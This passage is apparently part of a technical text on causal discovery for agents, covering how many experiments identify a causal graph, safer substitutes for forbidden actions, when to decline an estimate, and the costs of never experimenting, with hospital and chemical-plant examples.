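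### How many experiments settle a causal graph?

Sometimes an agent needs to know all the causal relations in a system. *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary* (Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines, 2012) gives the number of experiments this takes for N variables.

| Variables the agent can randomise at once | Experiments needed in the worst case | With 64 variables |
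|---|---|---|
| One | N − 1 | 63 |
| At most k, where k is below N/2 | (N/k − 1) + (N/2k) log₂ k | 19 if k = 8 |
| Any number | log₂ N + 1 | 7 |

For the last row, each of the 64 variables gets a different six-digit binary number. The first experiment randomises every variable whose first digit is 1, the second randomises every variable whose second digit is 1, and so on. Any two variables' numbers differ in at least one digit, so some experiment randomises one of them and leaves the other alone. If the other variable responds directly to the randomised one, the experiment reveals the arrow. If it doesn't, either the arrow points the other way or there is none, and passive records show which. Those records count as the seventh experiment, so an agent with a good log needs only six interventions.

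Eberhardt and colleagues assume there are no hidden common causes, feedback loops or selection effects, that faithfulness holds, and that each experiment is large enough to reveal every independence. They also assume the agent can set any variable. *Causal Discovery and Prediction* (2023) observes that most of this research assumes there are no hidden common causes and counts experiments without considering what they cost.

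If there are no hidden causes, an agent can learn how one forbidden variable relates to the others without changing it. Suppose the agent may not touch the relief valve but can vary the heating. If changing the heating doesn't affect the valve, and the two remain correlated in the log whatever other variables the agent controls for, the valve must affect the heating. With two forbidden variables, the agent may be unable to tell which one affects the other.

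This workaround fails when there may be hidden causes, because one could explain the correlation between the valve and the heating. *Efficient Intervention Design for Causal Discovery with Latents* (2020) proves that, for every pair of variables, the agent must then set each variable in at least one experiment where it doesn't set the other. The binary scheme can meet this condition for 64 variables with 12 experiments, two for each digit, one randomising the variables with a 1 and the other randomising those with a 0. But no scheme can meet it for a variable the agent may never set. Even randomised experiments generally leave several structures possible if the agent uses only independence tests, according to *Discovering Cyclic Causal Models with Latent Variables* (2013).

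A complete graph also doesn't give the size of an effect. It might show that the valve affects the pressure without showing how high the pressure would rise if the valve stayed shut.

### Gentler ways to vary an action

When an agent may not take an action freely, people can often let it vary something nearby.

| Source of variation | What it can show | What it can't show about a forbidden action |
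|---|---|---|
| Random choice between options already judged acceptable | Which acceptable option works better | Anything outside the acceptable range |
| Random encouragement, such as a recommendation that staff may ignore | The effect on cases where the advice changes the decision | The effect in cases where staff would always refuse |
| Rollout to sites in random order | The effect of a new policy at the first sites | Effects of anything the policy rules out, or harm that appears after the last site joins |
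| Short trials that someone can undo | Quick, reversible effects | Slow or permanent effects, which may be why the action is forbidden |
| Simulator | What follows if its model of the system is right | Whether the model holds where nobody has tested it |

Choosing at random between acceptable options does little harm if experts can't tell which is better. Kallus and colleagues point out that a log may already contain such an experiment. If doctors have no evidence favouring either treatment for some diagnosis, the choice may depend only on who is on duty. An agent can also run the experiment itself. If it randomises 5% of 100,000 decisions between two equally acceptable replies to a customer, it gets 5,000 trials and a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points for the difference between the replies.

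Encouraging a treatment is less efficient than assigning it. If a recommendation changes what doctors do for only 20% of patients, the standard error of the drug's estimated effect is five times as large as in a trial of the same size with full compliance, so the study needs 25 times as many patients to be as precise.

Staged rollouts can miss rare disasters. If the first 300 cases go well, the true accident rate could still be as high as 1%, because a 1% risk would produce no accident in 300 cases about 5% of the time. Ruling out a risk above one in 10,000 with the same confidence takes about 30,000 cases without an accident.

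Simulators vary in how closely they resemble the real system. Replaying a language model on a stored prompt runs the real model, so the replay is faithful as long as the prompt includes everything that influenced the output. A simulated chemical plant relies on equations that engineers have checked at ordinary pressures, and those equations may be inaccurate at the pressure where the forbidden action would be dangerous.

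### When to decline an estimate

An agent should not give a single number when several answers fit everything it is allowed to observe and it has no good reason to prefer one of them. It can still give a range and explain which observation would narrow it. Whether the range is good enough depends on the decision. In the earlier example with two hospitals, the whole range was above zero, so the drug was worth using on average. In the single hospital, the range included zero once hidden causes were allowed to double the odds of treatment, so the agent couldn't tell from the records whether the drug helped.

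Khanzadeh and colleagues give a formal procedure for deciding which predictions an agent can make. The agent starts with a set of candidate models that all fit the records. It runs an allowed intervention for which the models predict different results, discards the models that were wrong, and repeats until no allowed intervention below a chosen cost would separate those that remain. If the true model was in the original set, the remaining models correctly predict the result of every allowed intervention below that cost, including those the agent never ran. Their predictions may still differ for forbidden or more costly interventions, and the agent should decline to predict the result when they do.

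In experiments on image-recognition networks, this took an average of 13.6 edits per image. If every candidate fails, the agent knows that the original set was wrong. The danger is greater when the true model is missing but some candidates survive, because they can agree on a wrong answer. Where the candidates shared a mistaken assumption about the network, 20 extra random interventions exposed 69% of the invalid guarantees. An agent should therefore reserve some experiments for checking predictions that all its models agree on.

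### The cost of never trying

An agent that declines to estimate an action's effect still has to do something, and continuing as before can be the worse choice. In the hospital whose log made a good drug look harmful, 45% of patients recovered without the drug and 55% would have recovered with it. If the hospital treats 1,000 patients a year, 100 fewer of them recover when it avoids the drug.

A trial that gave the drug to a random half of 1,000 patients would have an 88% chance of detecting a difference this large. If the drug instead lowered the recovery rate by 10 percentage points, 50 fewer patients would recover during the trial, and the hospital could then stop giving it. With both results equally likely before the trial, the possible gain over several years is much larger than the possible loss.

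The maximin rule, which ranks actions only by their worst cases, can prevent such a trial forever. In the two-action example where action 1 succeeds 10% of the time, an agent following the rule would keep choosing action 1, because its worst-case success rate is 10% and action 0's is zero. Yet action 0 actually succeeds four times as often.

People can easily see the harm from a failed trial and blame whoever approved it. Patients who go without a better treatment usually don't know it exists, and no record links their deaths to the decision not to test it. An institution that counts only the harm from failed trials will therefore experiment too little.

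This argument depends on being able to stop after a bad result. A hospital can limit the harm by withdrawing a drug after 50 lost recoveries, but at a plant the first bad result could be an explosion. Even at the plant, the ban should cover only the dangerous action. If operators disagree about whether to open the valve at 7 or 8 bar and both pressures are well within the safe limit, refusing to test them protects nobody and may leave the plant running less safely than it could.
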